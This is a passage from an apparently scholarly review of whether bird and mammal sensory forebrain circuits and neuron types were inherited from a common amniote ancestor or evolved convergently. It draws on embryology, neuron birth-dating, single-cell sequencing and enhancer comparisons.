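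The circuits of the DVR and the neocortex could have a shared inheritance even if no neurons ever migrated from one region to the other. The first amniotes could have passed on genetic instructions for making input, integrating and output neurons, which their descendants came to use in different regions. The circuits would then be a case of deep homology.

### Puelles's case from the embryo

In *Thoughts on the development, structure and evolution* (2001), Luis Puelles argued instead, from the way the brain develops, that the neocortex evolved within a small dorsal part of the vertebrate pallium, whereas the DVR grows from the lateral and ventral parts. These regions already existed side by side and then evolved separately. In his view, the closest counterpart of the neocortex in birds is therefore the hyperpallium, and the DVR corresponds to the mammalian amygdala and structures near it.

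Puelles also had to explain why the neocortex and the DVR receive such similar signals. He suggested that mammals still have the old midbrain routes to the ventral pallium, and that some of their fibres grew side branches into the neocortex as it expanded. The neocortex would then receive its signals through a new extension of an inherited pathway.

*The telencephalon of tetrapods in evolution*, an earlier argument for separate evolution, acknowledges that such a scheme requires major changes in the pallium's connections since the first amniotes, but only minor changes in how embryos build it. Karten's hypothesis instead preserves the connections and requires large changes in development.

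*On the hodological criterion for homology* argues that connections should decide which bird structure matches the neocortex, because the neocortex is defined by its links with the rest of the brain. It cites the embryologist Gavin de Beer, who concluded that homologous structures can arise from different parts of the embryo and need not depend on the same genes.

De Beer's point weakens any argument from embryos alone, but arguments from connections are also open to doubt. Any brain that uses vision to guide action has to bring in visual signals, combine them with other information and send out commands, so selection could produce this sequence repeatedly. The paper also counts traits that arose through parallel evolution as homologous, so even if its criterion is right, matching connections would not show that the first amniotes had the circuit.

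### The dispute over the number of pallial divisions

Puelles's argument depends on the boundaries of the embryonic regions, which anatomists dispute. In the four-part model, which he helped to develop, the pallium of every vertebrate has medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral parts. The medial part forms the hippocampus. The lateral part forms the mesopallium in birds and, in mammals, the claustrum and insula, which lie at the side of the neocortex.

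A six-part model adds a dorsolateral region and another at the back of the ventral pallium. *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality*, a review by proponents of this model, explains that some parts of the supposed ventral pallium did not have the gene activity expected there. For example, the gene *Emx1* should be inactive in the ventral pallium's dividing cells, but it was active at the front and back ends.

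The four-part and six-part models both keep a boundary between dorsal and ventral pallium. In 2013, Erich Jarvis and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, in which the bird pallium is a continuum. The hyperpallium and the DVR, in their account, have similar patterns of gene activity and form parts of the same functional columns. If they are right, the boundary is much less important, and the DVR's position in the embryo is no longer a strong reason to deny that it matches the neocortex.

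The proposed counterparts of the DVR in mammals have also changed. *Sim1-expressing cells illuminate the origin and course of migration*, a study of the mouse amygdala, describes how Puelles and his colleagues later assigned the pallial amygdala its own embryonic field, separate from the ventral pallium that forms cortex. This makes a simple match between the DVR and the amygdala harder to defend. The match between the bird mesopallium and the claustrum relies heavily on one gene, *NR4A2*. *Controlling for activity-dependent genes and behavioral states*, which examines this evidence, warns that an animal's recent behaviour can affect such comparisons by changing the activity of some genes.

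Evidence from other reptiles supports the idea that the main regions are old, whatever their exact number. In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) compared the pallium of a turtle with that of a gecko. They found medial, dorsal and lateral cortices and a DVR in both, expressing largely the same transcription factors, and inferred that the last common ancestor of amniotes had these regions too. Turtles are more closely related to birds than to geckos, so the regions probably date back at least to the first split among living reptiles. Their presence in mammals makes an earlier origin likely, though the circuits within them may have evolved later.

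### Layer markers in birds and turtles

Gene activity offered a way to test Karten's hypothesis without relying on connections. Dugas-Ford, Rowell and Ragsdale (2012), in *Cell-type homologies and the origins of the neocortex*, looked for genes that mark the same neocortical layers in rodents and carnivores, then checked where these genes were active in birds and reptiles.

The markers appeared largely where Karten would have expected. *EAG* and *RORB*, which mark the input neurons of layer 4, were active in the entopallium, in Field L and in the input band of the hyperpallium. *ER81*, which marks the output neurons of layer 5, was active in the arcopallium and hyperpallium. In reptiles, the dorsal cortex is a thin sheet at the top of the pallium. In turtles, the input markers appeared at the front of this sheet and the output marker mainly towards the back. Dugas-Ford and colleagues concluded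 that all amniotes had inherited the two types of neuron, which form clusters in birds, areas in reptiles and layers in mammals.

*A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, a study of chickens and softshell turtles, likewise found that neurons with the markers of different neocortical layers lie side by side. Chick progenitors grown in culture can produce several of these types of neuron in the same order as mammalian progenitors do. This suggests that the common ancestor had this sequence, and that conditions in the bird embryo restrict which part of it each region uses.

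The 2026 work on reptiles makes such rearrangements more plausible. Jiménez and colleagues found one population of neurons at the front of the turtle's dorsal cortex and another at the back, where *etv1* (another name for *ER81*) was active. In the gecko, populations with similar markers lay one above the other. The same inherited populations therefore seem to form areas in the turtle and layers in the gecko, although the comparison used only a few genes.

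Karten could be wrong about the DVR even if Dugas-Ford and colleagues are right about the cells. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins*, a review of the rival hypotheses, points out that the bird hyperpallium contains both input and output markers. All the neurons of the neocortex could therefore correspond to neurons in the hyperpallium, as Puelles's hypothesis predicts. The markers in the DVR would then need another explanation.

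One possible explanation is that a neuron's connections influence which genes it expresses. *Thalamic activity-dependent specification of sensory input neurons in the developing chick entopallium* reports that activity from the thalamus helps determine the identity of the entopallium's input neurons, which contain an *EAG* marker. If signals from the thalamus promote the marker, neurons of different ancestry could share it because they receive the same kind of input.

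The evidence for output neurons also became less consistent as researchers examined more genes. Fujita, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *The chick pallium displays divergent expression patterns of chick orthologues*, examined the chick counterparts of genes specific to layers 5 and 6 of the mammalian neocortex. The genes were active in differing patterns, whereas a simple match would predict that they all mark the arcopallium. Comparing only a few selected markers can therefore make two neurons look more alike than they are.

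### Columns in the bird pallium

In the neocortex, vertical fibres connect the layers into narrow columns, and horizontal fibres link the columns. The bird pallium seemed to have a similar arrangement only in a few areas. Martin Stacho and colleagues changed that view in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020).

Researchers combined three-dimensional polarised light imaging, which shows the direction of nerve fibres in slices of brain, with tracers that show where individual fibres lead. *Conscious birds*, a 2025 review of the evidence for consciousness in birds, reports that the sensory pallium consists of layers and columns, with fibres running at right angles and the same small circuit repeated throughout. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, a review of how birds classify what they see, adds that the columns are very similar in the DVR and the hyperpallium.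 Long fibres cross the columns and connect them with areas for memory, movement and higher control. The areas that combine the senses and those that control movement are organised differently, so only part of the bird pallium resembles the neocortex in this way.

Ruhr University Bochum (2020), where the study's lead researchers worked, announced that birds and mammals probably use a partly modified version of a circuit from their last common ancestor. The imaging shows that the adult circuits are more alike than most anatomists had thought, but it doesn't show when they originated. It also complicates the use of columns as evidence of common descent, because the DVR and the hyperpallium have almost the same columns even though, on Puelles's account, they come from different regions. Either birds use one developmental programme in both places, or the two circuits evolved to be similar within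 the bird lineage. If they evolved to be similar, the circuits of birds and mammals could have done so too.

### The order in which the neurons form

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tried to settle the question by tracing how each circuit develops. They injected chick embryos with the label EdU on day 4, 6 or 8, which fall early, midway and late in the period when the pallium makes its neurons. Once the neurons had reached their final positions, the researchers counted the labelled ones at each station of the circuits. They used five to nine chicks for each stage and compared the results with the known order in which these neurons form in the mouse.

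They also labelled gecko embryos, on days 7, 11 and 15. A gecko's pallium has fewer specialisations than a bird's and may be closer to that of the first amniotes. They identified the stations using marker genes and a tracer that travels along nerve fibres. The table summarises the main order in each circuit.

| Circuit | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Output neurons | Input neurons | Integrating neurons |
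| Chick DVR | Input neurons and some output neurons | Integrating neurons | Neurons outside the visual circuit |
| Chick hyperpallium | Few neurons | All three kinds | All three kinds |
| Gecko DVR | Input neurons, in the outer part | Neurons in the centre | Neurons in the inner part |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Output neurons | Deeper neurons, probably including input neurons | Deepest neurons |

In the mouse, when a neuron forms largely predicts its role, and the last neurons to form become integrating neurons. Neither bird circuit follows this pattern. In the chick DVR, input neurons form first, and the last neurons end up in the inner nidopallium, outside the visual circuit. In the hyperpallium, when a neuron forms does not predict its role. The auditory circuit shows yet another pattern, with most neurons in Field L forming late.

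The chick results are fairly secure. A 1981 study that labelled neurons with a radioactive compound also found that the entopallium's neurons form first. Jarvis's group had found a different order, with the mesopallium last, but they inferred it from when certain genes become active. The activity of a marker gene is a poor guide to a neuron's age. *RORB*, for example, becomes active in the entopallium long after its neurons have formed.

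The embryos also differ in where the neurons come from. The neocortical circuit comes from a single region, but the DVR circuit comes from two. The ventral pallium forms the entopallium, nidopallium and arcopallium, and the lateral pallium forms the mesopallium. The chick therefore needs at least two kinds of progenitor, in different places, to make the whole DVR circuit.

Mammals also produce more neurons through intermediate progenitors, cells that divide again before they become neurons. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found few comparable cells in the early chick pallium, though they expect these cells to matter more later in development. Jiménez and colleagues found no dividing intermediate progenitors in turtle embryos, but their method detects only cells in the act of dividing, so they may have missed some.

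The DVR, the hyperpallium and the neocortex are also similar in that the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of each station form at the same time. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared the gene activity of individual neurons, and interpreted the differences among excitatory neurons as further evidence that the circuits were not homologous.

### The gecko's two circuits

The gecko's DVR develops like the chick's, with input neurons forming first. This complicates the contrast between birds and mammals, because it suggests that geckos and chicks inherited their DVR circuit from an early reptile that lived long before the first birds.

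The gecko's dorsal cortex, by contrast, resembles the mouse neocortex in that output neurons form first. Both structures come from the dorsal pallium. The simplest explanation is that the first amniotes already had a dorsal circuit that began with output neurons, and that the order changed in the lineage leading to birds. This requires one change after the circuit arose, whereas separate origins in lizards and mammals would require the same order to evolve twice.

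The evidence is thin, however. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only three gecko embryos for the early stage, three for the middle and two for the late one, too few for statistical tests. The gradient was also less distinct in the dorsal cortex than in the DVR.

Jiménez and colleagues, who include the senior researcher of the 2025 study, raise another doubt. Both studies mapped the dorsal cortex of the same species, *Paroedura picta*, but their maps seem to conflict. In the 2025 study, *Satb1*, which marks input neurons in the mouse, was most active in the deeper cell layer, below the output neurons. Jiménez and colleagues found high *Satb1* activity in the upper layer and more activity of *etv1*, the output marker, in the deeper one.

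If the newer map is right and the markers identify the same types of neuron in geckos as in mice, the neurons that form first could be input neurons. The gecko's dorsal cortex would then develop like its DVR rather than like the mouse neocortex. But the 2025 study has better evidence than markers for the output neurons, because a tracer placed in the thalamus travelled back along their fibres to the upper cell layer. The likeness between gecko and mouse is promising but unproven until someone combines the tracer, the markers and the neurons' time of origin in more embryos.

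### A model of growing circuits

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also asked how circuits that form in such different orders could end up working alike. They simulated a mouse circuit with 4,000 neurons and a chick DVR circuit with 8,000. The connections were random, with stronger links within a region than between regions. In simplified form, the activity of neuron *i* tends towards

*φ(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)*

Here *xⱼ* is the activity of another neuron *j*, *Jᵢⱼ* is the strength of its connection to neuron *i*, and *φ* is a curve that levels off, so that no neuron's activity can increase without limit. To reconstruct how the network had grown, the researchers started with the complete network and removed neurons at rates based on their measurements.

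The table of connection strengths, *J*, has eigenvalues, numbers that describe how much the network amplifies or weakens particular patterns of activity. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves in strength each time signals pass through the network and soon dies away, while one with an eigenvalue of 1.5 grows until the neurons approach their limit. As the simulated circuits gained neurons, their largest eigenvalues rose above 1 and the networks became active without any input, as the pallium of a real embryo does. With suitable connection strengths, the mouse and chick networks became active in a similar way despite their different schedules.

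The researchers then swapped the schedules of the three regions within each network and measured the effect using spectral energy, which increases with the randomness of the connections. The real schedules generally gave a higher value than the swapped ones in both species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues took this as a sign that similar functional demands had shaped both circuits.

The model shows that circuits can develop in a different order and still produce the same kind of activity. This provides little evidence about ancestry, because selection could have preserved an inherited circuit's activity while its development changed. Random connections also do not reproduce the specific chain of input, integrating and output neurons whose origin is disputed.

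### Testing the conclusion of convergence

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved their sensory circuits separately. They require homologous circuits to come from the same embryonic region and develop in the same way, which is partly a matter of definition. In *Variations of telencephalic development that paved the way for neocortical evolution*, Zoltán Molnár and García-Moreno, the senior researcher of the 2025 study, had already described homology as the product of a shared developmental programme. By that definition, a circuit that develops differently in birds and mammals cannot be homologous, even if every generation since the first amniotes has had it.

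Developmental system drift makes such a history possible. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider this alternative less likely, but concede that their method cannot definitively rule out homology.

Their main reply is that they know of no other brain circuit accepted as homologous that develops so differently across species. They contrast it with the cerebellum, whose neurons form in much the same order in all the amniotes they have examined. The cerebellum shows that such an order can last for 320 million years, so the lack of a shared order in the pallium is informative. But one stable circuit doesn't show that every inherited circuit has to be stable. The comparison is also partly circular if biologists use similar development to decide which circuits are homologous.

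They also reply that nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and that later research failed to confirm an early report of one in bony fish. Some researchers disagree about how old the cortical plan is. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the neocortex's basic connections, sensory and motor maps, and functions back to the earliest vertebrates.

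If amphibians have no such circuit, that is evidence against a very early origin, but the circuit could still have evolved after their ancestors split off and before mammals and reptiles separated. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues themselves describe similar three-stage circuits in mammals, birds and other reptiles. If these count as the same trait, inheritance from a common amniote ancestor explains their distribution with fewer evolutionary changes than two separate origins.

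The development of the DVR still gives good reason to think that its circuit evolved separately from that of the neocortex. The two structures develop from different embryonic regions, and their neurons form in a different order and come from different progenitors. Evidence from the gecko also suggests that the order in the DVR is old. Drift could explain any one of these differences, but explaining all of them requires considerably more change. Birds and mammals probably did inherit the set of pallial regions, the routes from the thalamus and perhaps the means of making input and output neurons from their common ancestor.

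The case for convergence is much weaker for the hyperpallium. It comes from the same region as the neocortex, and if the gecko results hold, the first amniotes may already have had a simple circuit there. Birds and mammals would then have enlarged and modified an inherited circuit, which is parallel evolution at most. The bird hyperpallium would also have kept the three stages but lost the order in which they form, which is the kind of drift that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider unlikely.

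Rueda-Alaña and colleagues suspect there are few efficient ways to build a circuit for this kind of processing. That would support the attractor inference, and the DVR is their best evidence for it. But both lineages began with a pallium that already received signals from the thalamus, so even this example shows only that evolution tends to reach the three-stage circuit from that starting point.

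## Which neuron types were inherited

Even if birds and mammals evolved their sensory circuits separately, those circuits may consist of neuron types inherited from their common ancestor. Biologists now test this by sequencing single cells from many species. So far, the results for inhibitory neurons are very different from those for excitatory neurons.

### How single-cell sequencing compares species

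Researchers separate a piece of brain into single cells or cell nuclei and count the RNA molecules in each one. Software then groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, and they treat each cluster as a possible cell type. To find out whether a chicken cluster has a counterpart in mice, they match the two species' genes and compare their activity.

When researchers compare neuron types in birds and mammals, the result depends on which genes they use. Genes have duplicated and disappeared since the two groups separated, so a chicken gene may have two counterparts in the mouse, or none. The simplest solution is to keep only the genes with exactly one counterpart in the other species, but that discards many others. Researchers can then compare all the remaining genes or only those for transcription factors. Every excitatory neuron needs the genes for releasing glutamate, so a comparison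 that includes them will find some similarity between almost any two excitatory neurons. Transcription factors reveal more about a neuron's type because they help determine it.

One common measure is the gene specificity index, which Maria Antonietta Tosches and colleagues used in a 2018 study of turtles and lizards. It divides a gene's activity in one cell type, *g*, by the gene's average activity across all the cell types in the sample, *ḡ*:

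*s = g / ḡ*

If a gene has an activity of 8 in one type of neuron and 2 in each of two others, the average is 4, so the index for the first type is 2. Researchers calculate the index for every gene and measure how strongly the values for a chicken type correlate with those for a mouse type.

The index also depends on which other cells are in the sample. If the researchers add three more types in which the gene's activity is 8, the average rises to 6 and the index for the first type falls to 1.33, even though the neurons of that type haven't changed. A study of one part of the pallium can therefore match neurons differently from a study of the whole.

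Another method, label transfer, matches each cell from one species to the type it most resembles in the other, which can produce a best match even when no true counterpart exists. A program called SAMap compares cells using all related genes, not only those with a single counterpart in the other species, and adjusts how it pairs those genes as it runs.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, whose study of the order of neuron birth also included sequencing, got conflicting results from different methods of comparing chick and mouse neurons. Most of their analyses kept Cajal–Retzius cells, a type of mouse neuron, separate from all the chick neurons. But a method that aligns the two species more forcefully grouped these cells with several chick clusters, some excitatory and some inhibitory. They called this grouping a mistake, and they were probably right, since it mixed neurons with opposite effects.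 Agreement between several methods matters because no single method provides a way to distinguish its true matches from its false ones.

### The inherited inhibitory neurons

Tosches and colleagues found in 2018 that reptiles and mammals share types of inhibitory neurons. The researchers could not clearly match the excitatory types, although some groups of turtle neurons resembled those in either the upper or the deep layers of the neocortex. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues summarise these results in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* and point out that most neuron types in the bird forebrain still had no known counterparts.

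Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) set out to find which neuron types birds and mammals inherited from their shared ancestor. *Science* published their study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, in 2025. They sequenced 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens, including 23,848 inhibitory and 45,425 excitatory neurons, and sorted the neurons into 46 types. They also sequenced 142,429 cells from embryos at eight stages between day 6 and day 19, shortly before hatching. They located most of the types by measuring selected genes in brain slices.

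For comparison, they sequenced the pallium of a lizard, the green anole, and added their own mouse cells to existing mouse data. They matched cell types across species by three methods: the gene specificity index, label transfer and SAMap. They reduced the samples so that each type had a similar number of cells, because a type with many cells could otherwise be easier to match.

Nearly all the inhibitory types in the chicken had clear counterparts in the mouse, and the three methods agreed. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a smaller and more selective sample. They labelled neurons that formed early in development and sequenced them 11 days later, obtaining 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. When they combined the data, the two species were well mixed in all four groups of inhibitory neurons. In four of the six excitatory groups, by contrast, more than 85% of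 the cells came from one species.

Fernando García-Moreno helped to lead both studies, so they are not fully independent. But they used different cells and partly different methods, and their results agree with the earlier work on reptiles. The first amniotes almost certainly had most of these inhibitory neuron types.

Most inhibitory neurons form in the subpallium, which lies below the pallium, and then migrate into the pallium. This origin may help explain why they changed so little while the excitatory neurons, which form in the pallium itself, changed a great deal.

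Birds and mammals nevertheless use the inherited types in different numbers and places. One part of the subpallium, the caudal ganglionic eminence, supplies many of the inhibitory neurons in the mammalian pallium but only about 6% of those in the chicken pallium. One neuron type, which contains the transcription factor *FOXP2*, is abundant throughout the chicken pallium. Its closest counterpart in the mouse lies in a small cluster of the amygdala, and its lizard counterpart is probably in a similar area. The simplest explanation is that this type was once confined to the amygdala and spread through the pallium in the lineage leading to birds.

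Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also found that nearly all the inhibitory neurons containing the protein parvalbumin in the chick DVR are in the areas that receive signals from the thalamus. In mammals, these neurons occur throughout the layers of the neocortex. This comparison is less secure, because whether a neuron contains parvalbumin varies with age and species, and parvalbumin alone does not identify a cell type.

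### Excitatory neurons with mammalian counterparts

The excitatory neurons that birds and mammals share most clearly are in the hippocampus, which forms the inner edge of the pallium and is important for memory. The mammalian hippocampus has several subdivisions, and anatomists did not know whether birds have them too. Zaremba and colleagues found one type of chicken neuron that matched the mouse's dentate gyrus and another that matched the neighbouring area CA3. The two chicken types lay in the expected order and also matched neurons in the corresponding part of the lizard brain. The counterpart of a third area, CA1, remained unclear.

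Another good match is a neuron type in the mesopallium, the part of the DVR that exchanges signals with the visual input area. This type closely resembled the main excitatory neurons of the mouse claustrum. It also resembled neurons in a part of the lizard's DVR that other researchers had already matched with the claustrum by genes, connections and function. Earlier comparisons between the mesopallium and the claustrum relied heavily on the gene *NR4A2*, whereas this one uses many genes and three species.

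Other mesopallial neurons resembled neurons in layer 6 of the neocortex, which nobody had predicted. Some matched the layer 6 neurons that send signals to the thalamus. Others matched neurons in layer 6b, the deepest part of the neocortex, as well as a group of neurons in the turtle's dorsal cortex. Layer 6b is the remnant of the subplate, a mostly temporary layer beneath the developing neocortex. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that the first amniotes already had such neurons, even though living reptiles probably have no subplate.

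Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also compared early excitatory neurons and found a similarity only between those in the chick mesopallium and those in the deep, lateral part of the mammalian cortex.

Mesopallial neurons in birds resemble layer 6 neurons in mammals in their gene activity, which is surprising because the two do different jobs. Mesopallial neurons connect mainly with other parts of the forebrain and combine information, as neurons in layers 2 and 3 do in mammals. If similar function had produced the similar gene activity, the mesopallium should resemble those upper layers instead. The match is therefore better evidence of common descent than a match between neurons with the same function would be. The mouse neurons that match the mesopallium are also all among the first to form in the cortex, so they may be parts of one inherited group.

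One weakness of this explanation is that, in the standard account of embryonic development, the mesopallium comes from the lateral pallium, while the layer 6 neurons that project to the thalamus come mainly from the dorsal and medial pallium. Either these neurons descend from one ancestral population that extended across several regions, or some of the similarity has another cause.

### The mixed origins of the hyperpallium

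Zaremba and colleagues found that the neurons of the hyperpallium belong to more than one family. The hyperpallium has seemed the best candidate for an inherited counterpart of the neocortex because both grow from the dorsal pallium.

The part of the hyperpallium that supposedly integrates information lies next to the mesopallium and contains the same types of neuron. These neurons also come from the mesopallial lineage in the embryo. The apical hyperpallium, which sends signals out, contains a type of neuron that most resembles those in the mouse subiculum, the main output area of the hippocampus. Only the input area, the intercalated hyperpallium, clearly came from a separate lineage in the embryo. Zaremba and colleagues think that only its neurons are homologous to neurons in the neocortex, specifically those in layers 4 and 5.

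This weakens the argument that birds and mammals each modified one complete dorsal circuit. Both may have inherited the input neurons from a common dorsal population, while birds built the rest of the circuit from neurons related to the claustrum, layer 6 and the hippocampus. However, the result depends on where the hyperpallium's boundary is drawn. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues use an older boundary that includes the disputed strip, and they treat the whole hyperpallium as derived from the dorsal pallium.

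### Two bird regions that become alike

The nidopallium, which is the largest part of the bird's DVR, lies on the opposite side of the mesopallium from the hyperpallium. Zaremba and colleagues found several of the same neuron types in both regions of the adult chicken brain. They had expected the neurons to differ, since the two regions come from different parts of the embryo. For most of the shared types, they found no gene whose activity differed significantly between the regions.

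They then examined which stretches of DNA were open, meaning accessible to the transcription factors that control genes. In 8,119 cells from a second chicken, they found 3,932 stretches that differed in openness between types of excitatory neuron. None differed significantly between neurons of the same type in the two regions.

Jarvis and colleagues had seen a similar resemblance in adult zebra finches, which supported their idea that the hyperpallium and the DVR grow from one continuous region. The chicken embryo data contradict that idea, because the neurons destined for the two regions formed separate lineages early in development, with quite different gene activity. The lineages gradually became more alike, but on day 19, a day or two before hatching, most of the neuron types that the adult regions share were still rare or absent. Hecker and colleagues found that the two regions were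 already very similar in chicks 15 days after hatching.

Neurons migrating from one region to the other could have produced the same result. Earlier experiments that tracked neurons until day 14 found no such movement, and Zaremba and colleagues saw no sign of it later. They suggest that the surge in sensory signals after hatching completes the change. Both regions process sensory information, so neurons with similar tasks may come to use similar genes. This fits the earlier evidence that signals from the thalamus help determine the identity of the entopallium's input neurons. But nobody has yet tested the idea directly, for example by depriving newly hatched chicks of sensory input and sequencing their neurons.

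The two regions have different embryonic origins, but a biologist who saw only the adult cells would probably conclude that they shared one. Comparisons of birds with mammals could lead to the same mistake, as simulations by Jiang and colleagues had already suggested. The chicken's pallium provides a real example of neurons that start out different and become alike.

The similarity between neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) is a limited guide to evolution over 320 million years. Both regions have the same genome, so a genetic program that evolved in one can appear in the other if the right genes switch on. Most of the shared neuron types resemble neurons in the lizard's DVR more than those in its dorsal cortex. The hyperpallium may therefore have gained a program that already existed in the DVR, although Zaremba and colleagues regard the origin of these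 neurons as unresolved. Birds and mammals have separate genomes, so they could converge this closely only if both had kept the necessary genes and the ways those genes interact.

### Predicting cell types from DNA

Hecker and colleagues compared bird and mammal enhancers, the stretches of DNA where transcription factors bind to control genes. An enhancer's DNA sequence can change almost beyond recognition while the same transcription factors still bind to it, so the researchers looked for the combinations of binding sites typical of each cell type, which they call its enhancer code.

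Researchers measured gene activity and open DNA in 23,179 cells from the chicken telencephalon, and also used two existing datasets from mice and two from humans. For each of the five datasets, they trained a neural network to predict from a stretch of DNA which cell types it would be open in. To predict well, a network has to learn to recognize the binding sites that distinguish one cell type from another.

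Hecker and colleagues devised three measures of similarity based on these networks, one of which tests a network on another species. For every chicken cell type, they took the 100 stretches of DNA that were most characteristically open in it and ran them through the networks trained on mice and humans. Although these networks had not been trained on chicken DNA, they matched the non-neuronal cells almost one to one and sorted the neurons into the correct broad classes. The reverse test, with mouse and human DNA, gave the same result.

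They also compared how much each letter of DNA contributes to a prediction. A letter is important if changing it makes a network much less confident that an enhancer belongs to a certain cell type. When networks trained on different species rely on the same letters, they have probably learned the same code. In an enhancer that controls a gene in microglia, the brain's immune cells, the importance scores from the five networks had an average correlation of 0.45. When the researchers mutated the binding sites that the networks had identified as important, the enhancer's activity fell in mouse microglia-like cells in the laboratory, so the scores reflected how the enhancer actually works.

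By these measures, non-neuronal cells and inhibitory neurons were very similar in birds and mammals, but excitatory neurons were much less similar. Excitatory neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex were most like those in the mesopallium, while upper-layer neurons were most like those in the hyperpallium and the nidopallium.

Evidence from both gene activity and enhancers now supports the match between the mesopallium and the deep layers of the neocortex. This match contradicts the simple version of each older theory. Karten's hypothesis pairs neurons by their place in the circuit, so it would pair the mesopallium with the upper layers, if with anything. Puelles's hypothesis pairs the mesopallium with the claustrum and insula rather than the layers of the neocortex.

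The match for the upper layers is weaker evidence about ancestry. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium of an adult chicken have nearly the same open DNA in their shared neuron types, so comparing enhancers cannot determine which of the two regions, if either, shares an ancestor with the upper layers. Two neurons that use the same transcription factors can open the same enhancers even if they did not inherit this pattern from one ancestral cell. Enhancer codes are a useful second source of evidence, but they have the same basic weakness as gene activity.

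### The ancestry of the DVR's input neurons

The disagreement between methods matters most for the entopallium, the DVR's visual input area. Karten, and later Dugas-Ford and colleagues, matched it with layer 4 of the neocortex. Hecker and colleagues also found that its neurons matched layer 4 when they compared gene activity using SAMap.

Zaremba and colleagues also found the layer 4 marker *RORB* in the input neurons of the DVR. But across many genes, these neurons most resembled a type of neuron in the mouse piriform cortex, which processes smell. These mouse neurons receive signals from the olfactory bulb and come from the ventral pallium, the same embryonic region as the entopallium. Several related chicken types slightly resembled neurons in layers 4 and 5, so the input neurons were an exception within their group.

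Evidence from embryos supports the connection with smell. At early stages, the whole nidopallial lineage was most similar to the developing amygdala, piriform cortex and entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus. In adult chickens, these similarities were mostly too weak to detect. Young neurons have had less time to acquire the gene activity tied to their function, so the embryonic match with the piriform cortex is probably a better guide to ancestry than the adult match with layer 4. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the visual input neurons of the DVR descend from older neurons that processed smell, and that they later began to use genes similar to those used in the neocortex.

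Woych, Ortega Gurrola and colleagues built an atlas of the salamander telencephalon and found that parts of the DVR date back to the ancestors of all four-limbed vertebrates. If so, the first amniotes had some of these neurons too. Mammals may have kept descendants of these neurons in areas such as the amygdala and piriform cortex, while the neocortex took over most of the processing of vision, hearing and touch.

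On this account, the input neurons of the DVR and the neocortex evolved the same function convergently from different types of ancestral neuron, much as squids and vertebrates evolved retinas with different types of photoreceptor. But both types of ancestral neuron were part of the pallium that birds and mammals inherited from the first amniotes.

### Cajal–Retzius cells

In the late nineteenth century, Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Gustaf Retzius independently described neurons in the developing mammalian brain that are now called Cajal–Retzius cells. These cells are among the first neurons to form in the cortex. They lie near its surface and produce Reelin, a protein that helps later neurons form layers. Since only mammals have a six-layered neocortex, many biologists regarded these cells as a mammalian feature.

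Rueda-Alaña and colleagues searched for them in their sequencing data and found them only in the mouse. The researchers listed the absence from the chick as one of the differences between the two pallia.

In 2026 Eli Gumnit, Maria Antonietta Tosches and colleagues published a different answer in *Current Biology*. Their 2025 preprint, *Evolution of Cajal-Retzius Cells in Vertebrates*, describes how they searched data from chickens, salamanders, zebrafish and the little skate, a relative of sharks, for neurons with the transcription factor *Tp73*, which is specific to most Cajal–Retzius cells in mammals. In all these animals, neurons with *Tp73* had similar positions and gene activity, and the researchers identified some of them as Cajal–Retzius cells. Santangeli, Kaessmann and Arendt have also reported the cells in the developing forebrain of a shark. The cells therefore probably existed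 in the last common ancestor of all jawed vertebrates, long before the first amniotes, according to *Early to Rise* (2026), BPoD's short notice of the *Current Biology* paper.

Researchers found that chickens have neurons with the core regulatory genes of Cajal–Retzius cells, but it is less clear whether these neurons serve the same function. Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) reports that the land vertebrates in the study produced plenty of Reelin in these cells, but the fish did not. Kizil Lab's *New Insights into Vertebrate Cajal-Retzius Cells* (2026), a summary by one of the contributing laboratories, instead describes strong Reelin production as a specialisation of mammals. According to both, the cell type is much older than its role in building the neocortex.

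The two chick results probably differ because the researchers searched in different ways. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only 3,123 chick neurons and compared overall gene activity at one late stage of development. A small population could easily be missing from that sample, especially since most Cajal–Retzius cells in mammals die once their role in development is over. Gumnit and colleagues looked for a specific set of transcription factors, which can reveal a relationship even when most other genes have changed.

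A search based on a few regulators can also pick out cells of other types. Gumnit and colleagues found that some neurons in the olfactory bulb, called external tufted cells, share most of the transcription factors typical of Cajal–Retzius cells, including *Tp73*, *Lhx1* and *Lhx5*. They think that both types arose from a single ancestral type involved in smell. Moreau (2023), in *Repurposing of the multiciliation gene regulatory network in fate specification*, describes how Cajal–Retzius cells reuse a network of genes that other cells need to grow many cilia. Regulators alone are therefore not enough to identify Cajal–Retzius cells, so the cells' similar positions in the brain are an important part of the evidence.

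Zaremba and colleagues found a clear counterpart of mammalian intermediate progenitors in chicken embryos, although such cells had seemed rare in the early chick pallium. Some of the chicken cells appeared to be dividing, though fewer than in mammals. The shark study by Santangeli and colleagues suggests that such progenitors are as old as the jawed vertebrates.

The two discoveries remove two of the differences that seemed to favour separate evolution. They don't show that birds and mammals inherited the same sensory circuits, because the cells involved help to build the pallium and are not among the three kinds of neuron in the circuit. The absence of a cell type from a small atlas is weak evidence that the species lacks it.

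### Broad classes and fine types

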